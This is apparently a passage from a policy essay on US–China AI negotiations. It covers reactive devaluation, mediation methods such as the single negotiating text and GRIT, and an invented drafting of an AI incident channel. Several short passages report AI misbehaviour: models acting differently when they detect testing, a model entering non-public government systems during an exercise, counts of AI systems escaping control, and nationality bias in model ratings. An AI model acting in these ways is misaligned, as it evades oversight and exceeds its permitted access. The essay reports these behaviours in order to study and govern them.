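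The articles made different appeals as well as featuring different speakers, so Musk's apparent advantage over Hawking could have come from the speaker, the message, or both. None of the speakers was Chinese.

The survey is still useful as a baseline. Americans weakly supported both cooperation and military investment, and the two opinions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). People with a strong fixed-pie belief would be expected to support one and oppose the other. On average, participants saw a 48% chance that the US and China would cooperate to make AI systems follow human values, and a 40% chance that they would cooperate to prevent AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties. The survey predates the chip controls of 2022 and today's AI models, so opinion may have changed a lot. It also had no Chinese participants, although the researchers planned to survey them later.

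#### A test that could separate the three views

A decisive experiment would use the same AI rule in both countries. Suppose each participant reads a one-page version of the 72-hour rule, which defines "serious incident" and binds both governments equally. Researchers would randomly assign one of four origins:

- the participant's own government wrote and proposed the rule
- the rival government wrote and proposed it
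- Singapore wrote and proposed it
- Singapore wrote it, and a coin toss decided that the rival government would present it

Like the lottery described earlier, the coin toss ensures that the rival's name gives no information about the rule's terms, so anyone who thinks worse of the terms after seeing it is reacting to the name.

The researchers would also vary whether compliance can be checked. They would tell half the participants that neither country could detect incidents the other had hidden. They would ask the other half to imagine a reliable method that reveals hidden incidents without giving inspectors access to laboratories. No such method exists yet. Four origins and two levels of checking would make eight versions.

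| Comparison | If bias decides | If people make reasonable inferences | If interests and verification decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival wrote the rule, compared with Singapore | Lower approval | Lower approval | Little difference |
| Rival presents Singapore's rule after a coin toss, compared with Singapore | Lower approval | No difference | No difference |
| Checking is possible, compared with no checking | The penalty for the rival stays about the same | The penalty for the rival shrinks | Approval rises by a similar amount whoever wrote the rule |

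Participants would mainly judge whether their country should accept the rule. They would also say which country would gain more and how likely the rival was to comply. To reveal differences in construal, the experiment would have them sort several invented incidents into serious and minor ones. If Americans count fewer incidents as serious when the rule is attributed to China, the attribution has changed what they think its words mean.

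Finally, participants would predict how people in the other country would answer. The researchers could measure false polarisation directly by comparing these predictions with the real answers. For example, Americans might guess that 30% of Chinese participants would accept the rule when 60% did.

The results could support more than one view. Suppose that, with reliable checking, 60% accept Singapore's rule, 52% accept it when the rival presents it after the coin toss, and 40% accept it when the rival wrote it. Acceptance is then 20 points lower when the rival wrote the rule. Eight of those points would be evidence of bias, because they remain even when the presenter's identity gives no information about the terms. The other 12 could come from reasonable inference, but they could also include some bias, because participants who know Singapore wrote the rule may read it more generously even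 when the rival presents it. Eight points would therefore be a minimum estimate of the bias.

Researchers would need about 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions. To find out whether checking reduces the rival's penalty by 10 points, they would have to compare two differences, which takes about 800 people per version. With eight versions, that makes 6,400 participants in each country.

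Some Chinese participants might hesitate to criticise a rule they believe Beijing wrote, which would inflate approval in the own-government group. But the main comparisons are between the rival and Singapore, so they don't require Chinese participants to criticise Beijing. Participants in either country may also think a loyal citizen ought to reject the rival's plan. Anonymous answers would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

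A survey of the public would not show how officials respond. Cerny and Truex reached nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals, so a smaller survey of that group is feasible. If half read Singapore's rule and half read the coin-toss version, both with reliable checking, the survey could detect a gap of about 13 points. Chinese officials would be much harder to recruit. The most realistic substitutes are Chinese participants in Track II dialogues, though people who volunteer to meet Americans are probably less suspicious of them than their colleagues are.

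## Negotiation procedures that change who is seen to make a proposal

If officials judge a draft partly by who wrote it, a mediator can help by changing the author. Most procedures for doing this predate research on reactive devaluation, and their reputation rests largely on negotiations that succeeded. Those cases are weaker evidence than experiments because nobody knows how the same talks would have gone without the procedure.

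### The single negotiating text

A single negotiating text is a draft that a mediator writes and revises, while the parties only criticise it. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, popularised the procedure, which has five steps:

1. The mediator interviews each side separately about what it needs and fears, without asking for a proposal.
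2. The mediator writes a rough draft and shows it to both sides, making clear that nobody has to accept it.
3. Each side says what is wrong with the draft.
4. The mediator revises it and asks for criticism again, for as many rounds as the text keeps improving.
5. The mediator asks each side for a yes or no to the whole text.

Neither side receives an offer from its rival, so there is no rival's text to devalue, and no concession looks smaller because the rival was willing to make it. Both sides also work on the same text, so they are more likely to notice where they construe it differently. The procedure does less to counter a fixed-pie belief, because officials can still guess which clauses the other side asked for and assume that those clauses hurt their own side.

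#### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter brought Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin to his retreat at Camp David. Smithsonian Magazine's *Two Weeks at Camp David* reports that Carter and his national security adviser feared a stalemate could lead to another war.

Sadat brought his own draft, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*. It opens by praising "the historic initiative of President Sadat", which would have made its origin obvious to Israeli readers. Saunders wrote the American version, *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, which names both the Egyptian and Israeli leaders in its first sentence and begins its preamble with the four wars of the previous thirty years. Much of that opening remained in the final accords.

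Within days, Sadat and Begin had argued so fiercely that they stopped speaking, and Carter became their go-between, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives. The Americans took their text to one delegation, noted its objections, revised the text and took it to the other. *Getting to Yes* counts 23 drafts in thirteen days. Carter drafted an agreement on the Sinai peninsula himself. Among his deletions, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, was a promise of "diplomatic, economic, and cultural relations", but the phrase was back in the final text. On 17 September the leaders signed two frameworks, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty the following March.

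Carter was not a neutral mediator. On the second day at Camp David, Sadat gave him a list of concessions Egypt was prepared to make and trusted him to put pressure on the Israelis, according to the Center for Israel Education (2018). In The Cairo Review's *Witnesses of Peace*, Carter's adviser William Quandt recalls that Begin was highly suspicious because he knew Carter was closer to the Egyptian position. But Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, says in an oral history published by the American diplomatic association ADST that Begin had been hoping for an invitation and accepted immediately.

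Begin did not treat the American text as neutral either. He told the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that one draft contained a formula that "inevitably leads to a Palestinian state". He may have been discounting the draft because the Americans wrote it, but this was also a serious objection to its content. The talks still continued, so a single text can apparently work even when one side distrusts the mediator, at least if both sides want an agreement and the mediator has something to offer them.

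Camp David shows that bitter enemies can reach agreement using a single text, but it is hard to say how much the text contributed or whether the talks would have failed without it. Carter also kept the press away, separated the Sinai from the Palestinian question and promised American help to replace Israeli airbases. According to LitCharts' study guide to *Getting to Yes*, Fisher took part in the drafting, so he was hardly an impartial judge of the procedure.

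The results were also uneven. Egypt and Israel have kept their peace, but the plan for Palestinian self-government failed, and Brookings (2016) notes that later events disillusioned Carter, Sadat and Begin. Carter and Begin disagreed almost at once about settlements. Carter believed Begin had promised to stop building them while the talks on Palestinian autonomy lasted, but Begin said he had promised to stop for only three months. The promise was meant for a separate letter, so it never went through the repeated criticism that might have exposed the difference.

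### A mediator's own proposal

A mediator can also write a complete settlement and ask both sides to accept or reject it as written. In one version, common in commercial disputes, each side replies to the mediator in confidence. If both accept, they have a deal. If either rejects it, the mediator announces only that there is no agreement, so a side that said no never learns whether the other said yes.

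Under the confidential version, the proposal no longer comes from the rival, and neither side learns that the other is pleased with it until both have committed. Hiding the rival's reaction could matter, because the Israelis in Maoz's experiment viewed a concession more favorably when they read that the Palestinians had rejected it.

The best experimental support for presenting a proposal through a third party comes from the 1986 arms survey, in which respondents rated the plan far more favorably when it was attributed to policy analysts than when it was attributed to Gorbachev. But those analysts had no history with either side and were not pressing anyone to accept the plan. Both parties may see a real mediator as biased, just as both sides saw the news coverage as biased in the hostile media study.

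The procedure also gives the mediator only one good chance. If a proposal fails, the mediator may not know which clause to change, whereas criticism of a single text would have revealed the problem earlier.

### When hidden authorship leaks

Sometimes a government secretly gives the mediator a draft and asks for it to appear under the mediator's name. The other side could then judge the draft more fairly, but if it finds out, it will know that both its rival and the mediator were willing to deceive it.

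Negotiations can suffer if one side even suspects that a mediator's proposals come from the other. Before the 2000 Camp David summit, American negotiators promised to show Israel their ideas first. Palestinian negotiators came to see American proposals as Israeli ones, and Aaron David Miller, a member of the American team, later wrote that the United States had acted as Israel's lawyer.

A rough calculation shows how much secrecy can cost. Suppose a draft would win 80% approval under a mediator's name and 44% under the rival's, as in the 1986 survey, but only 20% if people discovered that the mediator had disguised a rival's text. If the chance of discovery is *q*, hiding the author raises expected approval only when:

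80(1 − *q*) + 20*q* > 44

This holds when *q* is below 60%. If discovery also reduced approval of later drafts by a total of 60 points, the limit would fall to 30%. Officials, journalists and intelligence agencies all have reasons to find out who wrote an AI agreement, so a 30% risk of discovery is not especially high.

If officials have good reason to suspect a rival's draft, a mediator who hides its author also withholds evidence that would help them judge it.

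Both problems are smaller when the parties know how the procedure works. They can agree in advance that the mediator will combine ideas from both sides without saying who suggested each clause. If someone later leaks that Beijing suggested a deadline, Washington will not have been deceived, because it had agreed not to ask. Its experts will also have had several rounds to look for traps.

### Ranking options before anyone offers one

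Each side can also state its preferences before it knows what the other will offer. A mediator lists several possible rules and asks each government to rank them in private. The mediator then looks for a rule, or a combination of rules, that both ranked highly. When the offer arrives, officials can compare their reaction with the ranking they made before their rival had proposed any of the rules.

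The Stanford divestment experiment shows why ranking proposals beforehand might help. Students saw each plan as a smaller concession once the university was about to adopt it, and an earlier ranking would have recorded their original opinions. The experiment did not test whether reminding students of such a ranking would have kept their opinions from changing, and there seems to be no direct test of this on negotiators.

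Geoffrey Leonardelli and colleagues (2019) tested a related tactic, in which negotiators open by offering a choice of several packages that are equally valuable to themselves. They found that these negotiators did better than those who opened with a single package, and that recipients were more likely to see the choice as a sincere attempt to reach agreement. The rival still writes the packages, but the recipient decides which one to take further.

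Private rankings give governments a reason to bluff, since one that wants a warning rule might rank it low to win a concession for accepting it. The rankings would also be valuable to an intelligence agency because they show what each side would settle for. The mediator can reduce bluffing by asking governments to explain their rankings, but keeping the rankings secret requires strong security.

### Exchanging concessions at the same moment

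In a simultaneous exchange, the two sides agree on a pair of concessions and then announce or carry them out together. Neither side has to move first, and officials judge the pair as a whole rather than finding fault with the other side's concession before making their own.

Timing alone doesn't prevent cheating. Suppose each side gains 10 from the other's concession and loses 4 by making its own. If both deliver, each has a net gain of 6. But if only one delivers and the other secretly withholds its concession, the side that cheats gains 10 and the other loses 4.

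Splitting the exchange into four equal rounds reduces the danger. Cheating in the first round saves 1, but if the other side then stops, the cheater loses 1.5 in each of the three remaining rounds. The honest side can lose at most 1. A side gains from cheating only in the last round, when no later rounds are at stake, so both sides still need a reason to protect their reputations.

This method suits concessions that can be divided and checked immediately, such as releasing prisoners or publishing documents. It is harder to use for a promise to report future incidents, because neither side can fulfill it right away.

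The evidence for these procedures is mostly anecdotal. In September 2026 the White House announced the incident channel on a Friday and China's State Council did so the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Neither had to welcome the other's announcement first. But the announcement required so little of the two governments that they might have agreed to it regardless of which announced first.

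### A series of small unilateral steps

A government can avoid making an offer at all. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT, which works as follows:

1. One government announces that it will take a series of small steps to reduce tension, and says what they will be.
2. It carries out each step on schedule, whether or not the rival responds.
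3. It invites the rival to do something similar but does not demand a particular response.
4. It takes larger steps if the rival joins in, while always keeping enough strength to defend itself.

The rival has no text to reject, and the announcement makes a friendly step harder to mistake for an accident or a trick. Repeated steps give even a sceptic some evidence. Suppose an official sees a 5% chance that the rival is sincere, and each step is 1.5 times as likely from a sincere rival as from an insincere one. By Bayes' rule, the official should raise that estimate to 37% after six steps and 75% after ten. This assumes that each step is independent evidence. If the official suspects that the rival planned all ten easy steps as a show, the later ones should count for much less. The steps must therefore involve some sacrifice to work as costly signals.

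GRIT has more experimental support than the other procedures. In a 1978 review, Svenn Lindskold found that laboratory studies broadly supported its main features. People in repeated games tended to cooperate more with an opponent who announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out. But those games had clear payoffs, and the players could see exactly what the opponent had done.

The historical evidence is less clear. In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff used reported events between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1948 to 1989 to compare the effects of Gorbachev's arrival in power, the main Soviet arms control initiatives and American pressure. Gorbachev's arrival explained most of the improvement. The initiatives mattered too, but hostile behaviour offset their effect. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of the leader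 and the initiatives are hard to separate, since a different leader might never have taken the initiatives.

They also note that the political scientist Alexander George thought the Soviet test moratorium had too many conditions to be a true GRIT measure. Gorbachev brought the moratorium closer to Osgood's design when he extended it without American participation.

A better example is from the autumn of 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts about a week later. By then the Soviet Union was breaking up, so both leaders had an urgent shared interest in keeping those weapons under control. The episode fits GRIT, but that shared interest might have led to the cuts even without the process GRIT describes.

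### Facts that both sides produce

In disputes about what is technically possible, it is easy to dismiss a rival's answer. One way around this is to produce the data jointly, as American and Soviet seismologists did when they monitored the Soviet test site in 1986.

The arrangement began outside government. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes a May 1986 workshop in Moscow where Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council proposed jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

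The scientists chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use, which made explosions easier to pick out. They also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried a signal. American opponents of a test ban had argued that the Soviet Union could make a nuclear explosion look 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge cavern. Anyone who distrusted Soviet figures could now ask the Americans who had recorded the data.

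The project changed some minds in Congress. Von Hippel (2013) reports in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram in the House. The House voted for limits on testing in August 1986, but the Senate did not have enough votes until six years later. Joint monitoring had weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban, but not the administration's other reasons for testing.

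Later projects had similarly mixed results. American negotiators had refused to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea, saying that inspectors could not tell them from conventional ones without intrusive searches. In 1989 a Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a warhead aboard a ship at distances of up to 70 metres. The two governments still left a verified limit out of their main arms treaty, though they agreed to a politically binding ceiling of 880 missiles each.

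Joint visits could also show that each side was partly right. In 1987 Velikhov took an American delegation to a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Washington said broke a treaty on missile defence. The visitors concluded that the radar was for early warning, not for directing a battle. But its location did break the treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister later admitted.

These success stories come from people who took part in them, and even their technical details need checking. Von Hippel's 2013 article says a September 1979 recording shows a 500-ton chemical explosion at the Soviet site, while the 2026 article calls the same event a small nuclear test.

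For AI, the closest equivalent would be a joint experiment on a question that affects both countries, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on this subject in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Scientists could use an open model so that neither country had to reveal a secret one.

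### Who could mediate on AI

A mediator needs both governments' consent, and none of the main candidates has clearly secured it.

| Possible intermediary | Washington's position | Beijing's position |
|---|---|---|
| Track II dialogues | Allows them, but gives them no authority | Allows them, and can influence who takes part |
| International AI Safety Report | Did not endorse the 2026 edition | Endorsed the 2026 edition |
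| UN scientific panel | Voted against its membership | Voted in favour |
| Singapore | A close partner, with some concern about chip smuggling | A familiar host, but also an American security partner |

Track II dialogues are the easiest to use, because neither government has to accept responsibility for what their members write. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West. Over time, these dialogues can also separate an idea from the person who first proposed it. An article in Lawfare suggested an AI hotline two years before the governments agreed to the incident channel. By then, scholars in both countries had made similar suggestions.

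The weakness of Track II dialogues is that their participants cannot commit their governments. The Track II participants Kimmel surveyed were more hopeful than former officials on nearly every topic, perhaps because they do not have to get an agreement through a government. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing in more technical experts. That would improve the drafts but would not provide the political approval they need. At an event covered by China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that official talks matter because they show Beijing's support.

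The International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, could supply definitions that neither government wrote. But Britain started the report and provides its secretariat. China backed the second edition, while the United States declined to in February 2026, as TIME reported at the time. Washington might therefore need more than the report's endorsement to accept a definition.

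The UN panel has the same problem in a stronger form. Its rules allow no more than two members from any one country, so it has a better claim to balance than most expert bodies. But the United States objected to the UN's role, and balanced membership does not address that objection. American officials could therefore see a UN definition as hostile even if Chinese officials saw it as neutral.

Singapore is probably the best available host. In 2025 it brought together researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research, published as the Singapore Consensus. It has also hosted sensitive summits, including Trump's first meeting with North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. However, Singapore gives American warships access to its bases and has joined the US-led Pax Silica. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have said whether it would accept Singapore as the author of a draft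 on AI. Beijing might accept Singapore as a host but want a Chinese expert on the drafting team.

### AI systems as drafters

An AI model could write the text instead. The best-known example is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and tested with more than 5,000 people in Britain.

Participants in small groups first wrote their opinions on a public question. One language model produced several possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the best overall predicted ranking and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

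This study is the closest thing to an experimental test of a single negotiating text, since people criticised and revised a draft that none of them had written. But it did not compare that draft with the same draft attributed to an opponent, so it cannot show how much the change of author helped. The participants also represented only themselves and had nothing to lose by agreeing.

In a 2024 study, Jinzhe Tan and colleagues gave language models 50 written disputes and asked them to choose and write a mediator's next message. Evaluators rated the models' messages as at least as good as those of human annotators in 84% of cases. Today's models are much stronger, so drafting skill is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Trust is a bigger obstacle, because nearly all of the best models come from American or Chinese companies, and each government could suspect models from the other country.

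A model may also be biased by who it is told made a statement. In 2025 Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich had four language models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. When the researchers named no author, the models' ratings were largely similar. All four models agreed less with the same statements when told that a Chinese person had written them. The drop was especially large for the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, so using a Chinese model would not necessarily protect Beijing's proposals from this bias.

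Those models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. A mediator can check by asking a model to rate the same clauses twice, with the countries' names swapped the second time. If the ratings change, the mediator should remove the names or use another model. The mediator could also have an American and a Chinese model independently criticise the same unsigned draft. The mediator should not give either model the confidential interviews unless that model runs on a machine both governments trust, because the interviews reveal what each side would concede.

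### Drafting the terms of the incident channel

A single text would suit the incident channel. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that Bessent publicly announced the American proposal for the channel, so it is too late to hide who suggested it. But the channel's definitions and alert thresholds are still undecided, so neither government has to defend its own version yet. In this invented example, both governments ask a retired Singaporean diplomat to draft the definitions and thresholds, with one American and one Chinese engineer as advisers.

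#### The interviews

The mediator first asks each government what it fears. The Americans say that China might delay a warning until it is useless, and that a full American report could reveal a flaw they haven't fixed. The Chinese say that Washington might decide alone what counts as serious. The Chinese concern is real. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, identifies the right to define a severe threat as the main unsettled question and says Beijing insists on reciprocity.

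Both sides agree to leave out export controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governments had already kept them out of the talks on the alert system.

#### Sorting cases before drafting

Before writing anything, the mediator gives each side the same twelve cases, some invented and some real, and asks which would require an alert. EconoTimes reports one of the real cases, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports another, in which an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst spotted the error.

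Suppose the two sides agree on only seven of the twelve. The Chinese consider the cargo ship an obvious incident, while the Americans consider it a military matter outside the channel. The mediator learns that they interpret the case differently before either side has a draft to defend.

#### Choosing thresholds

Existing rules and proposals differ greatly. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, and a short policy paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, suggests figures for the US and China.

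| Source | People affected | Money | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI safety law, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in damage | n/a |
| EU rules on financial firms' computer systems | Over 10% of users, or 100,000 clients | Over €100,000 | Over 24 hours, or two or more member states |
| Proposed US–China reporting system | More than one person dead or seriously harmed | Over $200,000 | Critical infrastructure disrupted for over an hour |

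If the mediator copied California's figures, the text would look American and would miss most early warnings. But the lowest thresholds could overwhelm the channel with alerts. Huxiu cites a British count of 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day worldwide. If each case required an alert, officials would soon stop reading the alerts.

Waiting for harm can also delay escalation, because a developer may know that its model has been stolen long before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend escalating immediately, whether or not harm has followed, when a model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or a developer loses control of a model. The mediator adopts the last two triggers and limits the first to confirmed help that could endanger the other country.

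#### Three drafts

The first draft has one sentence: "Each government will promptly warn the other of any serious AI incident." The Americans object that "promptly" sets no deadline, and the Chinese ask who decides what is serious.

The second draft replaces "serious" with the three situations and adds a fourth, in which an AI system disrupts power, water, hospitals or payments for more than an hour and the effects could cross a border. It gives each government 72 hours to send a warning. The Americans now say 72 hours is too long when a model is spreading between computers. The Chinese worry that Washington would treat an early warning as a confession.

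The third draft splits the warning into two parts. Within 24 hours, a government states only what kind of incident has occurred, when it began and whether it has been contained. Within 72 hours, it gives a fuller account, which may leave out unrepaired flaws. Under the draft, giving a warning is not an admission of responsibility. Either government may also ask whether an event meets the definition, and the other must answer within a day, so neither controls the definition alone.

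Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommend that the channel exclude incidents clearly attributed to a state and leave questions of blame to other bodies. The mediator adopts this but requires a government to send the first warning even if it does not yet know who caused the incident, because finding out can take weeks.

The cargo ship remains the hardest case. The mediator proposes that military errors stay outside the channel unless they put the other country's civilians or property in immediate danger. The Americans accept this only after the mediator adds that a government does not have to name the military unit or the system involved. When both sides sort the twelve cases again, they agree on eleven.

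#### The final vote

The mediator then asks each government privately for a yes or no, and promises to announce the result only if both say yes. The Chinese and English versions have equal authority, and a note explains that "AI" and "super intelligence" refer to the same systems. If both governments accept, they publish the text at the same hour.

The text also requires a monthly test message and names a duty officer on each side. Elmgren and Koh point out that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after crises in 1999 and 2001, and that the existing defence line needs 48 hours' notice for a call. A warning due within 24 hours would miss its deadline if sent over that line.

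If one government says no, the mediator can privately ask why. By then the government has criticised three drafts, its own engineer has checked the wording, and its rival has never proposed the text. Reactive devaluation would therefore be a less likely reason for the refusal, though the government might still suspect the mediator. More likely, it would be unwilling to reveal its incidents or doubt that the other side would report its own.

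## Methods that change how each side sees the other's offers

Negotiators cannot always hide who proposed a rule, and leaders who sign an agreement usually want credit for it. Psychologists have tested several ways to get people to judge an offer more fairly even when they know who made it. Most of these experiments involved Israelis and Palestinians, and nobody seems to have run one on diplomats.

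### The language of the proposal

The simplest change is to present an offer in the reader's own language. Grant and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution* with Jewish Israelis whose first language was Hebrew and second was English. Participants read the same plan for Israeli-Palestinian security cooperation in either Hebrew or English, then rated how good it was for Israel from 1 to 9.

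| Study | Readers of the plan | Hebrew | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 5.93 | 4.86 | 1.07 |
| 2 (preregistered) | 411 | 4.82 | 4.33 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 404 | 4.85 | 4.20 | 0.65 |

The differences range from about a quarter to half of a standard deviation. In the first study, the researchers also varied whether the plan came from an Israeli or a Palestinian delegation. The Palestinian label lowered the rating by 0.69 points, a recent confirmation of reactive devaluation. Presenting the plan in English instead of Hebrew lowered it by more. A Palestinian plan in Hebrew scored 5.57 and an Israeli plan in English scored 5.19, although chance could explain that gap.

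Readers in both languages thought the plan was about equally good for the Palestinians, so English did not simply lower every score. The Israeli delegation's plan benefited from Hebrew just as much, so participants did not seem to be rewarding the Palestinians for the courtesy of writing in Hebrew. In the third study, participants who read the plan in English reported more hatred (3.17 against 2.63) and less sympathy (3.91 against 4.37), and these feelings accounted for roughly half of the effect of language. Kahn, Liberman and colleagues (2016) similarly found, in *Intergroup Sentiments, Political Identity, and Their Influence on Responses*, that Jewish-Israeli students' feelings generally predicted their responses to peace proposals, even after allowing for political identity.

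The samples overrepresented left-wing, secular and educated Jewish Israelis, and participants read alone and answered questions immediately afterward. Grant and colleagues suggest that a foreign language may feel worse because it takes more effort to read. If so, a Chinese diplomat who has worked in English for twenty years would react less strongly. The effect might also differ in face-to-face talks, where using one side's language could seem to give that side higher status.

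In the AI Dialogue, each government could take the easy precaution of presenting its proposals in both languages at once. It would be better still for a joint team to write the Chinese and English versions together, instead of translating a finished English text at the end. Joint drafting would also expose differences in how each side interprets the terms. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security", so a clause on "AI safety" might seem to cover cyberattacks in one language but not in the other.

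### Teaching people about naive realism

*Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts* (Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments that tried explaining naive realism to people who might have this bias. Two were with Jewish citizens of Israel and one was with Palestinian citizens of Israel. Some participants read a short description of the bias and others read a neutral text. Participants then said how open they were to the other side's account of the conflict.

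In the first two experiments, the description made hawks more open, among both Jews and Palestinians. It did not change how open doves were, perhaps because they were already more open. In the third, hawks were better than doves at recognising the bias in themselves after reading about it.

That is surprising, because most students in the bias blind spot research denied a bias they had just shown. The difference may lie in how the researchers raised the subject. The students had to say whether particular ratings they had made were wrong. Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin say in *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?* that the description of naive realism did not mention the conflict or the rival, so it gave readers less to defend themselves against.

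People who are open to a rival's history may still reject its offers, and the experiments measured openness soon after the lesson. Knowing about bias also does not always protect people from it. The Berlin School of Economics describes an experiment in which participants read a one-sided account of genetically modified mosquitoes. The account still influenced them, even though the researchers had told them that it was biased and had been assigned at random.

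A longer version of the lesson explains why societies in conflict develop one-sided stories. *The Informative Process Model as a New Intervention for Attitude Change* describes teaching people that such stories meet basic psychological needs in every society at war. *Stories and Communication Behaviors in Conflict* summarises two later studies of Jewish Israelis, in which this lesson gave people mixed feelings about their own side's story, and those mixed feelings predicted support for peace talks.

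### Exaggerating people's own views

A paradoxical thinking campaign tries to make hardliners back away from their view by agreeing with it and taking it to an absurd conclusion, whereas ordinary persuasion contradicts them.

The best-known test of paradoxical thinking took place in a small, largely right-wing Israeli city in the autumn of 2015, during a wave of knife attacks. For six weeks, according to Jacobs's *Can Paradoxical Thinking Promote Peace?*, residents saw a campaign of 20-second videos, billboards, brochures and balloons. The campaign argued that Jewish Israelis had to keep the conflict going because they needed it to feel moral.

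*Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention* (2016) compares 215 residents of the city with 320 similar people from other places, before and after the campaign. The participants did not know the questionnaires were connected to the campaign. Hawks in the city became less attached to beliefs that support the conflict. They also gave less support to aggressive policies and more to conciliatory ones than hawks elsewhere did.

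Everyone who saw the campaign lived in one city, so another local event could explain part of the change. But there is also an earlier field study by Hameiri, Porat and colleagues, *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace*. Its participants were more likely than a control group to vote for dovish parties, and the effects were still visible a year later, according to Quartz's *Inside the lab using mind-changing psychology experiments to solve the Israel-Palestine conflict*. Such long follow-ups are rare. *Neural alignment during outgroup intervention predicts future change of affect towards outgroup* cites a review of research on reducing prejudice in which only 8% of studies checked for an effect even one day later.

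Paradoxical thinking is easy to get wrong because the message can be too mild or too extreme. In *The Paradoxical Thinking 'Sweet Spot'*, Hameiri, Idan and colleagues (2020) gave 201 Israelis who opposed health care for asylum seekers one of four editorials arguing their own side, each more extreme than the last. Among people with strong moral convictions, the second most extreme version loosened opinions more than the milder ones did. The most extreme version was so absurd that readers rejected it outright.

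Paradoxical thinking can also backfire. Winter and Knab (2025), in *A paradoxical thinking approach to reduce resistance against climate policy*, asked people exaggerated questions about wind farms, such as why the government was deliberately hiding the case against them. Among people prone to conspiracy theories, those asked the exaggerated questions became less supportive of wind farms and more willing to protest than those asked neutral questions. Among people less prone to conspiracy theories, those asked the exaggerated questions became less open to opposing views than those asked neutral ones. These differences had disappeared a week later, and some may have arisen because the neutral questions made people more favourable.

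The effect of an extreme statement also depends on who makes it. *The (de)polarizing effects of extreme political rhetoric* reports experiments in which extreme statements from the opposing party polarised voters, while those from their own party made them more moderate. Beijing therefore could not use extreme statements to moderate American hawks. An American politician might do so by declaring that the United States should refuse any warning from Beijing about a runaway Chinese AI model, even if the model were heading for American hospitals, because Beijing would enjoy sending it.

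### Symbolic concessions

Some people refuse to trade an issue at any price. Psychologists call what they are protecting a sacred value, whether or not it is religious. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed the compromises in question. Each participant judged one of three hypothetical deals. In one of the settler experiments, they were:

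- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank in exchange for peace
- the same deal, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years
- the same deal, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them

The first deal already ruled out taking in any refugees, so the Palestinian concession in the third version gave Israel little in practice.

When the deal included a material benefit, such as money, participants who disliked the compromise but did not regard the issue as sacred became less hostile, as an economist would expect. Those who did regard it as sacred (46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and over 80% of the refugees) became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition.

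The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on them. Among settlers, it cut the odds of strong support for a violent response by three-quarters. Among Palestinian students, an equivalent Israeli concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so they were probably not treating the concession as evidence that the other side would comply. The researchers found less extreme opposition to hypothetical deals, but they did not show that people would support a real one.

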